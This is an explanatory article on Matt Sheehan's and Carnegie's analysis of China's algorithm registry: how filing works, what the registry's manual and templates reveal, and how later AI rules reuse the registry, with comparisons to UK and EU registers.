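# Matt Sheehan and Carnegie's analysis of China's algorithm registry

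## What is the algorithm registry, and how did Carnegie come to study it?

China's algorithm registry (算法备案系统, literally "algorithm filing system") is an online system where companies report to the state on algorithms that shape what people see and do online, such as those that rank search results, pick the next video or set a courier's delivery time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has run it since March 2022. A company fills in forms and uploads a report on the algorithm's risks. The CAC then issues a filing number and publishes a short version of what the company sent in.

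Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has written about the registry since its first year, with Sharon Du and later Scott Singer as co-authors. They focus less on the contents of any single filing than on how running the registry taught the regulator's officials about the technology and gave them a tool they could reuse.

### Filing and licensing

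Filing (beian, 备案) is a long-established practice in Chinese administration. A company that files puts something on record with the state and, in principle, does not need permission to go ahead. A licence is permission that the company must have before it can offer the product. China's rules for websites have long used both. In the text that WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes, a commercial site needs an operating permit, which officials have 60 days to approve or refuse, while a non-commercial site only has to file.

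On paper, algorithms fall into the filing category. The CAC set up the registry under its rules on recommendation algorithms, and two later sets of rules rely on it. One covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video, and the other covers generative AI services. The dates below come from China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) for the deep synthesis rules and from Conventus Law for the generative AI rules.

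| Rule | Signed or issued | In force | Issuing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC and three other agencies |
| Deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC and two ministries |
| Generative AI (interim measures) | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other departments |

The rule covers more than the word "recommendation" suggests. Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), covers algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content or filter searches, as well as those that dispatch workers and make decisions. That last category includes the algorithms of food delivery platforms.

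Only providers of services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" have to file, meaning those that could sway what people think or help them act together. The rules define neither phrase. Article 24 gives these providers ten working days from the start of the service to report their name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content they intend to make public. They must report any later change within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days if they close the service.

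The authorities then have thirty working days to respond. If the materials are complete, they grant the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If something is missing, they refuse and explain why. Read literally, Article 25 gives officials no other ground for refusal, and the service is already running by the time they look at the form. Practice has since moved somewhat towards licensing. A provider that ignores the duty to file gets a warning and an order to comply. Officials suspend updates to the service and impose a fine only if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial amount for a company the size of Tencent.

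Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules, in the version on the legal database CYRILLA, also requires providers that meet the same public opinion test, and the firms that give them technical support, to follow the 2022 procedure.

### How Carnegie came to the subject

Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a journalist, and reads Chinese, according to his Carnegie Endowment staff profile, *Matt Sheehan*. His interest in the CAC's algorithm rules predates the registry. In January 2022, two months before the rules took effect, *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) compared three bodies competing to govern AI: the CAC with its binding rules, a think tank under the industry ministry that was developing tests and certificates, and the science ministry with its ethics principles. Sheehan wrote that the CAC had "the clear upper hand".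 The commentary highlights the requirement that algorithms spread "positive energy" and the duty to explain them to users whose rights they infringe, but does not mention filing.

Few others noticed it either. What changed matters was the CAC's release, in August 2022, of the first thirty filings, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Four publications followed:

- Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used the public filings and the registry's user manual to work out what the CAC was collecting.
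- Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, surveyed the three rules and argued that the registry could act as "regulatory scaffolding" for later ones.
- Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, followed the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, and the registry with them, back to their sources.
- Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, placed these rules in a longer swing between control and growth in Chinese AI policy since 2017.

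Du was a junior fellow at the time of the 2022 commentary. Singer now runs the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* with Sheehan. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so "Carnegie's analysis" here means the views of Sheehan, Du and Singer, and mostly Sheehan's.

Sheehan planned the 2023 and 2024 papers as the first two of three. The third, which was to analyze the generative AI rules and the debates over their drafting, seems never to have been published. The *About Matt* page on Sheehan's personal site lists the 2024 paper among selected work but no sequel, and the notes to the 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper cite the first two parts but no third. The 2025 paper does spend a few paragraphs on the drafting debate. The CAC's April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, scholars and companies objected, and the July version was less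 strict.

The text of the generative AI measures did not change the registration procedure, as Sheehan notes, and required providers to meet their obligations under the two earlier rules. But generative AI brought the biggest changes to the registry in practice, and the series stops just before them, where its method would have been most useful.

### Reverse engineering

Sheehan calls that method "reverse engineering". It involves splitting the finished regulation into terms, concepts and requirements, then tracing each one back through the four layers of what he calls a "policy funnel" to find where it first appeared and who was pushing it.

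The top layer, real-world roots, consists of new kinds of apps or public scandals that create demand for a rule, and economic conditions that limit what regulators can do. The next layer is the ideology of the Communist Party and Xi Jinping, which determines what counts as a problem. Sheehan finds little sign that Xi has managed AI rules personally; he sets a direction and leaves the details to others. In the third layer, the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists argue over remedies. The party and state bureaucracies, at the bottom, draft the text and negotiate over it.

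Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" through state media and found only scattered uses before late 2016, when criticism of the news app Toutiao began to build. That December, Zhang Yiming, the founder of Toutiao's owner ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app didn't need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, replied within the month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more, and in September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The concern behind the first rule was therefore who decides what people read, and it arose some years before anyone drafted a rule about AI. In Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), an interview for the China Media Project, Sheehan said of the regulators, "They didn't start from the technology, they started from a problem".

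Sheehan acknowledges that ideas "pinball" between the funnel's layers rather than falling neatly through them, and that each rule has its own history. A funnel this loose can fit almost any sequence of events, so the evidence has to come from tracing individual rules, not from the diagram.

Those traces vary in strength. Article 20 of the recommendation rules protects workers when algorithms set their shifts and pay, which is unusual for a rule about online content. Sheehan connects it to a September 2020 magazine exposé on food delivery riders, and advisers who worked on the drafting confirmed in conversation that the exposé prompted the provision. That is about as strong as evidence on Chinese rule-making gets. The evidence on "deep synthesis" is less complete. The phrase had never appeared in state media before Tencent's research institute promoted it in May 2020 as a more neutral word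 than "deepfake", and in January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft. Sheehan says how it got there "remains a mystery".

### Where the registry came from

The best documented part of the registry's origins is its link to earlier filing systems. Chinese authorities keep such systems for construction projects, published books and the colour of each car, and most ask only for basic information. After the internet arrived, the bureau that later became the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set one up for non-commercial websites. The CAC created one for blockchains in 2019, so the officials who drafted the recommendation rules in 2021 had a familiar model to follow. Sheehan still does not treat the registry as inevitable, because such systems usually appear only when a new regulation requires them; mobile apps, for example, had none until August 2023.

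The public opinion test also has a forerunner. In 2018 the CAC issued a document on security assessments for internet services that used the same two criteria, public opinion and social mobilisation. Sheehan thinks this document is the likely model for the self-assessment reports that companies now upload. Many companies were still confused at first about which applications the test covered, and the first batch of filings ranged from search-engine filters to apps that recommend parenting tips. Companies must file for each algorithm rather than each app, and Sheehan reports that some had to make more than five filings for a single app.

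The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found dates from 2016. A college student had died after receiving bogus medical treatment that he found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine, and the case caused an uproar. At a forum on the case, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry of algorithms that would include Baidu's. Liu argued that without one, neither the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had tampered with search results for money. He took up the issue again in 2019, telling the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms publicly. Sheehan does not claim, or offer evidence, that anyone at the CAC took the idea from Liu.

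The other possible inspiration for the registry is New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, created under an order from the mayor. The CAC has limited in-house expertise in the technical and legal side of AI, so it relies on outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. Sheehan reports that one of these experts, whom he doesn't name, pointed to the then-new directory during the consultations on the recommendation rules. He says only that it is "possible" the directory inspired the registry.

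The dates count against New York as the source of the idea of a registry, since Liu proposed one about five years before the CAC drafted its rules. New York is more plausible as a model for the public part of the system. Earlier Chinese registries did not publish descriptions of how registered items work. The algorithm registry does, and its descriptions resemble New York's, which also give a basic account of an algorithm's purpose, how it works and sometimes its data. But Liu's 2019 demand for public disclosure would explain this feature about as well, and Sheehan's evidence does not show which explanation is right.

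Whatever influence one system had on the other, they cover different organizations. New York's directory is limited to algorithms that public agencies use, so it shows residents a little of how their government makes decisions about them. One entry describes a model for evaluating teachers, which compares their students' results with projections based on economic disadvantage, disability and earlier achievement. China's registry is aimed at private companies, and it gives the public some information about them and the state much more.

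## What did the registry's user manual reveal?

The first thirty filings, from August 2022, let outsiders see what companies were telling the CAC. Most entries were a single page of six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". Sheehan and Du found the answers so general that they conveyed almost nothing, so the two turned to the registry's user manual for their December 2022 commentary.

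### The public entries

Their example is "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social media platform Weibo. According to the filing, the algorithm adds up a topic's search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Anyone asked to design a trending list would probably come up with something similar. The formula omits what an outsider could not guess, such as how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period, and whether staff can remove a topic from the list. Sheehan and Du argue that if this were all the CAC received, it would learn nothing useful about how companies trained their algorithms or how the algorithms might perform.

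Some companies disclose a little more. The video platform 优酷 (Youku) publishes a notice about its filed algorithms under similar headings. Its recommendation algorithm uses people's gender, age, region, and viewing and search history to predict what groups of viewers will like. Its search algorithm combines keyword matching with a neural network, then spreads out similar videos in the results. These details would be of little use to a rival's engineers, but they do let viewers know that age and gender affect the recommendations.

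The entries are vague partly because companies write them. An undated guide from the Guangzhou city government (广州市政府), *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the text for publication among the four main documents that a company there has to prepare. The text has to cover the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, where the company uses it and what it is for. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘 2025), a critical article by a law student in Chongqing, argues that companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose, and that many regard their algorithms as trade secrets. Those companies have good reason to disclose only what people could have guessed.

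### The manual, screen by screen

Companies could download the manual from the registry's landing page. It includes screenshots of the online forms, which Sheehan and Du compared with the published entries.

On the most demanding screen, titled "Detailed Algorithm Attribute Information", a company must name each open-source dataset and each of its own datasets that it used to train the model, and say where the data came from. It must also state whether the algorithm's inputs include biometric data, such as faces or voices, or other personal information. The public entries contain none of these answers.

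On another screen, "Algorithm Basic Properties Information", the company uploads its "Algorithm Security Self-Assessment" as a PDF. The CAC doesn't publish these reports. The Chinese word for security (安全) also means safety, so a report with that title could be about hackers, accidents or political content. The manual names two other sections, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but doesn't show their pages.

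*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, has since supplied much of the missing information. The detailed attributes it lists include the model's architecture, the algorithm's logic and the measures for reducing risk. The last two probably belong to the sections that Sheehan and Du knew only by title, although the paper does not match them to those sections.

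Pi and colleagues also describe two parts of the filing that the 2022 commentary did not discuss. The first covers the company and includes its business licence, a signed letter of commitment, and identification and proof of employment for the person responsible for the algorithm. Officials must approve this part before the company can file details of the algorithm itself, according to the Guangzhou municipal government. The second covers the product, including how users reach the algorithm within an app, how many people use the app each month, what control they have over personalisation and how the company protects minors. Though not very technical, these details may be as useful to a regulator as any description of a model, because they show which algorithms reach the most people and whom to call when something goes wrong.

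The recommendation rules cover algorithms of the "generation and synthesis" type, while the later rules cover "deep synthesis", and it was unclear whether these were different things. The online form offers them as a single option, which in practice settled this small legal question, according to 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

### More and less than expected

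The commentary's main finding is that the registry required both more and less than people had thought. Filings had to cover datasets and a self-assessment, which the public entries left out. Sheehan and Du concluded that the filing requirement apparently did not give the government direct access to the algorithms or their source code, as some observers had believed it did, and wrote that further reporting supported this conclusion.

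A screenshot of a compulsory field in the manual is good evidence that the CAC asks for that information. The lack of a field for source code is weaker evidence that the CAC doesn't ask for it, since a manual for an online form would not mention what officials request by phone or during a visit. Still, the much fuller list of documents that Pi and colleagues give doesn't include source code either, even for generative AI, where officials also test the model.

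The manual also dates from the registry's first year. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on conversations between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. Those conversations left the impression that the procedures were "poorly formalized and constantly changing", and the sources sometimes contradicted each other. The 2022 screenshots are therefore a reliable guide to what the CAC first asked for, but a less reliable one to what a company faced two years later.

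### Comparisons with Europe and with model cards

Sheehan and Du considered the EU's Digital Services Act the closest regulatory parallel, since it requires audits of recommendation algorithms and more transparency about them. In December 2022 the act was so new that nobody had yet seen what the disclosures would look like, so they could only call it another experiment worth following.

The information the CAC collects overlaps a good deal with what appears in model cards, the short documents that AI developers publish to describe a model. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto introduced the idea. Most cards describe the kind of input that suits the model, some of its limitations and its results on basic performance measures. Many also cover its architecture, uses, training data and handling of sensitive data.

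Model cards focus on performance, and they address bias by comparing a model's results across demographic groups. Experts and lay readers get the same document. The registry focuses on security, and the public gets a much thinner version than the state does. The two overlap somewhat, since some model cards cover security and some Chinese filings deal with reducing harm to vulnerable groups, such as migrant food-delivery workers. But Chinese citizens aren't invited to evaluate bias themselves. That is left to the government, which can also define what counts as security and as a security risk. In Sheehan and Du's view, this makes the Communist Party the "ultimate arbiter" of such questions.

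Any regulator that demands a risk assessment has to define risk, so a state definition doesn't by itself make China unusual. The more important difference is that people outside the government can't read the assessments, and so can't argue that a company or the CAC has overlooked something. Scholars and journalists do influence which problems the rules address, as the delivery riders' case showed, but they have no part in judging a particular algorithm.

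The state's definition has also become more explicit since 2022. A national standard for generative AI from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took effect in November 2025. An annex to the standard lists the main security risks in training data and model output. The annex is for reference only, but it gives companies an official list to start from when they assess their own models.

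### What goes into the self-assessment

In 2022 the self-assessment was the largest gap in the evidence. Sheehan and Du wrote that it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. They thought it probably dealt with control over public expression, because the recommendation rules focused heavily on the spread of information and companies had registered algorithms that "dispose of illegal information and content". They thought it might also cover the misuse of generative AI, or adversarial attacks, in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to make it fail.

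The file-sharing service 阿里云盘 (Aliyun Drive) describes the kind of algorithm behind the first guess. It scans the text, pictures, audio and video that users upload, store or share, grades each item by its estimated likelihood of posing a risk, and handles items differently depending on their grade. Its targets include pornography, fraud and "feudal superstition".

The best evidence of what companies write in their self-assessments comes from the CAC's own templates, which Pi and colleagues analysed. There are seven templates, although the rules name only five types of algorithm. The lawyers 王 and 杨 explain in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* that one of the five, "retrieval and filtering", covers both algorithms that find content to match a query and algorithms that screen content against set conditions. Each has its own template. Generative AI also has two, one for companies that serve the public and one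 for those that supply the technology to other businesses.

All seven templates require measures to reduce risk and to protect users' rights. The other requirements vary:

| Template | Content governance | Content diversity | Evaluation of decisions | Model security | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Information retrieval | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
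| Content filtering | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ranking and selection | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scheduling and dispatch | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generative AI, service to the public | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI, technical support | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The manual largely supported the guess about public expression. Five of the seven templates require "content ecosystem governance", which concerns the kind of material that circulates online. The exceptions are the templates for scheduling and technical support.

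The guess about generative AI was also broadly right, since those templates emphasize national security, misinformation and harmful outputs. The evidence on adversarial attacks is less clear. Such attacks would fit under model security, which three templates require, but Pi and colleagues do not say what companies must write there.

Sheehan and Du did not foresee how much the reports would differ by type of algorithm. For recommendation and ranking, the templates focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy. This complicates the contrast with model cards, because Chinese companies do have to consider bias, though they report on it to the state. Oddly, the template for personalised recommendation has no data security requirement, even though such algorithms run on personal data. The form's question about personal information partly fills this gap, but companies can answer it with much less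 than an explanation of how they protect the data.

Accounts still differ on whether the reports are cursory or comprehensive. 解 and 赵 describe the self-assessment as one of the two weightier documents in a filing, along with a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. They say the self-assessment contains fairly substantive material on how the company organises its security work, its internal rules and its protective measures. 刘 is more critical, saying the templates call for generic, surface-level information and don't require more detail for riskier algorithms.

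Both descriptions can be true. The templates differ by type of algorithm but, according to 刘, not by level of risk within a type. If so, an app that recommends parenting tips would answer the same questions as one that picks the news for hundreds of millions of people. The amount of detail in the answers would depend on the company and on how hard officials pushed.

Officials do push back on filings to some extent. The rules give them thirty working days, but 解 and 赵 reported in August 2023 that a filing usually took two to three months, because companies often had to correct or add to their materials. So someone at the CAC was reading the filings closely enough to send them back. It is harder to establish what the reviewers were looking for. 刘 describes the review as purely formal, a check on the paperwork and not on the algorithm. Pi and colleagues, who worked mainly from public documents,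 could not see how officials verify technical claims or whether they have the capacity to do so.

Even a full and honest filing might not explain why a deep learning model makes a particular recommendation, because its developers often cannot explain it themselves. Sheehan and Du doubted that research into the inner workings of such models, known as interpretability, would soon be good enough for regulators to use. They also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand the filings, citing a report that ByteDance's staff had to resort to metaphors when they met its officials.

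## Did the registry teach regulators and make later rules easier?

Sheehan and Du ended their 2022 commentary by defending the attempt to build a registry, although officials who need metaphors to follow a company's engineers seem unlikely to get much out of a technical one. They wrote that before the registry, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". They argued that even a rough picture of the country's influential algorithms could show the CAC where it lacked information and give it "scaffolding" for demanding more from companies.

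In July 2023 Sheehan expanded on this remark. He argued that the registry is a standard tool for making companies disclose information, so an agency drafting a new rule can write it in and adjust the questions. He called this "regulatory scaffolding". He conceded that the information companies were then filing might turn out to be useless to regulators, but thought the tool would still be worth having. He also argued that running the registry gives officials "bureaucratic know-how", as they get to know the companies, find out what they themselves don't understand, and train or hire staff to fill the gaps.

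The text of later rules can show whether the CAC reused the registry, but judging whether anyone there understands recommendation algorithms better than in 2022 requires different evidence.

### Why a reusable tool suits Chinese rule-making

A government can regulate AI through its training data, algorithms or computing power, or it can set requirements for what a product does and leave the method to the developer. Sheehan found China unusually focused on algorithms. China requires a separate filing for each algorithm, sometimes more than five for one app, and he took this as a sign that regulators believe they must understand individual algorithms, and perhaps intervene in them, to regulate well. The registry also collects information about datasets, though, and the demand that AI output reflect "Socialist Core Values" is a requirement about results.

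This choice probably made the registry easier to reuse. A video feed, a face-swapping app and a chatbot are very different products, but each runs on an algorithm that a company can name and describe on a form. The form works least well for large language models, which can do so many things that an official learns little from a statement of their purpose. The CAC eventually added a separate procedure for them.

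Sheehan describes China's approach as "vertical and iterative". A vertical rule covers one application of a technology, or a group of related ones, while a horizontal law such as the EU's AI Act tries to cover them all. The approach is iterative because the government responds to a flawed rule by issuing another. The clearest example is the deep synthesis rules, which the CAC and two ministries finalised five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text already covered most generative AI, but the drafters had been thinking about deepfakes. The labels it required made more sense for a faked video than for a chatbot's text, and it left out services that work offline. Within five months the CAC had published a new draft that covered almost the same applications. Companies can find the overlap confusing, but Sheehan says regulators accept that.

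The registry's value for later rulemaking depends partly on how many narrow rules China goes on to write. Without an existing disclosure procedure to reuse, regulators would have to design one for each new rule, whereas a country that passes one comprehensive law has to do so only once.

### The record of reuse

China has written several, and at least three of them use the registry directly.

| Rule | In force | Use of the registry |
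|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Applies the 2022 filing procedure and extends it to firms that supply the technology |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Requires filing under the 2022 rules, along with a security assessment |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Adds labelling requirements to the filing procedure, according to Pi and colleagues |
| Human-like AI companions | July 2026 | Requires filing under the 2022 rules and adds a yearly check |

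The deep synthesis rules soon produced far more filings than the thirty in the registry's first batch. The seventh batch of deep synthesis filings alone, from August 2024, contained 487 algorithms (Digital Policy Alert, *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, 2024). According to Guangzhou's guide, generative AI providers who meet the public opinion test must follow the filing procedure in the recommendation rules.

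The evidence that the registry helped with later rules is weakest for the labelling rules, which require visible notices on AI-generated content and hidden tags in the file's metadata. Pi and colleagues say that China added these requirements to its existing registration procedures, but cite only a newsletter. Singer and Sheehan have described the labelling rules twice, in 2025 and 2026, without mentioning a link to the registry.

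The companion rules are the best case. They cover AI products that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

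The rules changed considerably between the draft and the final text, which Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) translates. The draft could have covered almost any chatbot, but the final version exempts customer service, work assistants and other services without continuing emotional interaction. The CAC dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user brings up self-harm, but banned virtual partners and relatives for minors. It kept the draft's filing requirement. Article 26 requires providers to complete algorithm filing under the recommendation rules, and requires the CAC's offices to verify the materials every year. The yearly check is a new burden, since the 2022 procedure only made companies report changes. The drafters borrowed a whole procedure in one sentence and tightened it in the next, which is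 very close to what Sheehan predicted in 2023.

The same rules suggest that officials also wanted more than a registry filing would give them. Article 22 requires a separate security assessment when a companion service launches, and again when it passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report goes to the provincial CAC office and must cover matters such as how the company handles users in crisis, how long people use the service and how old they are.

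Carnegie's own emphasis has shifted too. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) analysed the December draft without discussing the registry, and called technical standards China's "new favorite tool for AI regulation". The first two sets of AI rules relied on standards only indirectly. The generative AI rules badly needed them, because companies couldn't work out how to test a model from an instruction to uphold socialist values. TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards for the CAC, supplied the tests some months later. The standard for the labelling rules took effect on the same day as the rules themselves. For companions, TC260 invited submissions for a standard while the rules were still in draft. One of its members, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, had already proposed that a chat should count as emotional interaction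 if the system met two of three criteria.

So the registry is now one of several reusable tools. Officials use it to see who offers what, while the standards set out what companies must do. This is consistent with the 2023 argument, which presented the registry as an example of such tools, but it means the registry deserves less of the credit if later rules were easier to make.

On 9 November 2026 a single filing system for "new technologies and new applications" replaced the separate algorithm registry and blockchain filing system. It also covers generative AI and deep synthesis. The CAC announced the change in a short notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The new system uses the web address that the law firm Han Kun (2023) gave for the algorithm registry.

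The merger is good evidence for the scaffolding claim, though it also makes the algorithm registry look less special. The registry and the blockchain system that preceded it are now parts of a general filing system for new technologies. The CAC said it made the change to standardise filing and to make it easier for companies and the public to file and look up entries online. It announced no change to the rules.

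It is harder to say how much easier this made the later rules, because nobody has compared the time officials spent on rules that used the registry with the time spent on rules that didn't. The drafting clearly became shorter, but it is doubtful that the administration became simpler, since the lawyers who spoke to ChinaTalk in 2024 found the procedures constantly changing.

### The national AI law that Sheehan expected

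Sheehan thought China's narrow AI rules were leading to a single comprehensive law, as its narrow internet rules had. Through the 2000s and early 2010s, Chinese ministries issued regulations on particular online activities. As these accumulated, the state began work on a broader law that would draw on them, which became the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. In June 2023 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year. Sheehan wrote that there were no firm deadlines but that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision.

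Sheehan's forecast of an AI law was wrong. By February 2024 he was writing that China was "debating whether" to have one at all. Singer and Sheehan (2025) reported that the government had delayed its plans and chosen incremental changes to existing rules. They wrote that the delay came when a weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT had made leaders worry more about growth than control. In January 2026 the Han Kun lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that China still had no statute devoted to AI. On Sheehan's slowest timetable, the law would have been finished by about mid-2026.

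Regulators kept issuing narrow rules instead. 段, 王, 洪 and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that within a few weeks in spring 2026, ten agencies issued measures on ethics review, the rules on AI companions came out, and the CAC published draft rules on digital humans. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), other lawyers at the same firm, described the regulatory system that April as largely complete. It consisted of departmental rules for separate applications, built on general laws about data, privacy and cybersecurity.

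China's AI rules may still lead to a national law, as its internet rules led to the Cybersecurity Law, but more slowly than Sheehan expected. He thought the process would be faster for AI than for the internet, where it took more than a decade. The lack of a national AI law has, if anything, strengthened the argument that the registry serves as scaffolding for later rules. Sheehan had thought the registry would be especially useful while China prepared that law. Because there was no such law, the CAC kept writing narrow rules, and the registry got more use than it might otherwise have had.

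### What officials have learned

There is much less evidence that the registry gave regulators technical know-how. It starts with the press report that CAC officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details" when they met with ByteDance.

Sheehan has used this story in two ways. In 2022, he and Du took it as a sign of the CAC's limited expertise. In July 2023, he wrote of "AI companies" without naming ByteDance, and called such meetings awkward but probably necessary for officials to learn. The story supports the first reading quite well, but it would support the second only if later meetings went better. The 2023 paper doesn't describe a later meeting or name anyone the CAC hired or trained as a result.

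Two years later, Singer and Sheehan (2025) stated the claim more firmly. They wrote that the first two sets of rules gave CAC regulators "hands-on experience" with AI companies and their products, and that officials learned what information was useful and what interventions were technically feasible. This is plausible, since people who process thousands of forms usually learn something. But the sentence has no footnote, although the paper has more than ninety.

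One episode in the same paper is evidence against this. By April 2023 the CAC had run the registry for a year, yet it still proposed a truth and accuracy requirement for generative AI that it later had to soften. Singer and Sheehan call the original standard "effectively impossible". The companion rules were also softened between the draft and the final text. The draft required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations. In February 2026 Singer and Sheehan identified this provision as likely to be softened, and the final text limits it to sensitive personal information.

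If officials had learned from the registry what was feasible, their first drafts of later rules would probably reflect it. So far, that knowledge has appeared mostly in the final versions. A strict first draft could be a negotiating position, though, and regulators who listen to objections are also learning.

The best indirect evidence is the quality of the forms. Pi and colleagues think that the seven self-assessment templates reflect a sophisticated understanding of the technology. They may well be right, but that understanding may not be that of the officials who read the completed reports, since any of the CAC's outside advisers could have helped with a template. Consistent with this, Singer and Sheehan explain in their 2026 article that officials can keep regulations fairly general because they leave definitions and methods of compliance to "the more technically proficient standards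 bodies".

Sheehan's original claim was that regulators would build relationships and learn whom to ask, as well as gain technical skill. The CAC seems to have made progress on the first two, but there is no direct evidence on whether its own staff have become more expert.

### What the registry data add

Pi, Li and Singh's 2026 study is the most systematic attempt so far to work out what the registry is for. Pi and colleagues compared the registry with the UK government's register of algorithms, using official documents such as rules, guidance and blank forms to examine each one's aims, legal basis, scope, information requirements, and arrangements for publishing and updating. They then counted the published entries. For China this meant combining the Word files that the CAC releases in batches, because the registry had no searchable public database.

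By November 2025 the registry had 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities. About 76% of the entities had registered a single algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19, so the burden of repeated filing falls on a few large companies. The registry was designed for news feeds and trending lists, but generative AI made up 87% of the entries, counting both public services and technical support for other businesses.

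Regulators can gain know-how from figures like these without understanding neural networks. Pi and colleagues argue that a register can reveal the shape of an industry even when each entry is nearly empty. The AI company DeepSeek, for example, first appeared in the batch of June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. But DeepSeek was then one obscure name among many, so its entry seems more revealing in hindsight than it was at the time. The counts may also be inflated, because several local governments pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. Still, the CAC now has a list of who is building what, which it didn't have in 2021.

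Pi and colleagues adopt the phrase "regulatory scaffolding" from Sheehan and use it for both of his claims, that the registry is a reusable tool and that regulators are building know-how. All their examples support the first claim: the extension to generative AI, the separate templates, the labelling rules and the draft companion rules. They repeat the second claim without adding evidence from inside the CAC. They say they studied how the registers are meant to work and did not assess whether either is effective.

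They also misread one point in Sheehan and Du's earlier commentary, citing it for the claim that some people call algorithm registers "futile". Sheehan and Du wrote that people had often called China's early attempts to control the internet and social media futile. They argued that the government had proved those people wrong by slowly learning about the industry and then tightening its controls, but they left open whether it could do the same with algorithms.

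### Can other countries borrow the structure?

Sheehan argued in 2023 that governments that reject the content of China's rules can still learn from their structure. A disclosure requirement can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight in another. The British register may illustrate this, although Pi and colleagues do not report that anyone copied it from China.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that public bodies use, such as chatbots and systems that help officials make decisions. It was voluntary when it began in 2021 and became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. The number of records grew from fewer than ten in 2022 to about eighty in 2025. Departments fill in a standard template with a short summary and a much longer technical section, and the government publishes both in a searchable database. The public can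 therefore read far more about a registered algorithm in Britain than in China.

But no regulator reviews the records, and a department that fails to file faces no penalty. One entry describes a tool that two police forces developed to grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The entry lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise of an impact assessment before the tool goes into use. As of 2025 the forces had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, although other sources revealed that they had put the project on hold. The register has not become a basis for later rules, and Pi and colleagues also found that its scope and questions have hardly changed since it began.

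The comparison is imperfect because a government needs fines less when it registers its own tools than when it registers private companies. Even so, it suggests that Sheehan's "structure" has to include more than a form and a database. China's registry could grow because companies have to file, officials send back inadequate filings, and the agency that runs the system also writes the next rule. Democracies can set up similar arrangements, but they have to do more than copy the form.

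The structure of China's registry is also a little more tied to the content of Chinese policy than Sheehan suggests. Companies must file if their algorithms can influence public opinion, a criterion that makes sense for a government worried about political speech. Another country would need its own criterion. The EU's AI Act uses risk, and requires a database of high-risk AI systems, including those of private companies. That database will be a fairer test of Sheehan's claim than the British register, provided someone checks what companies enter.

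## Is it still a registry, or has it become a licence?

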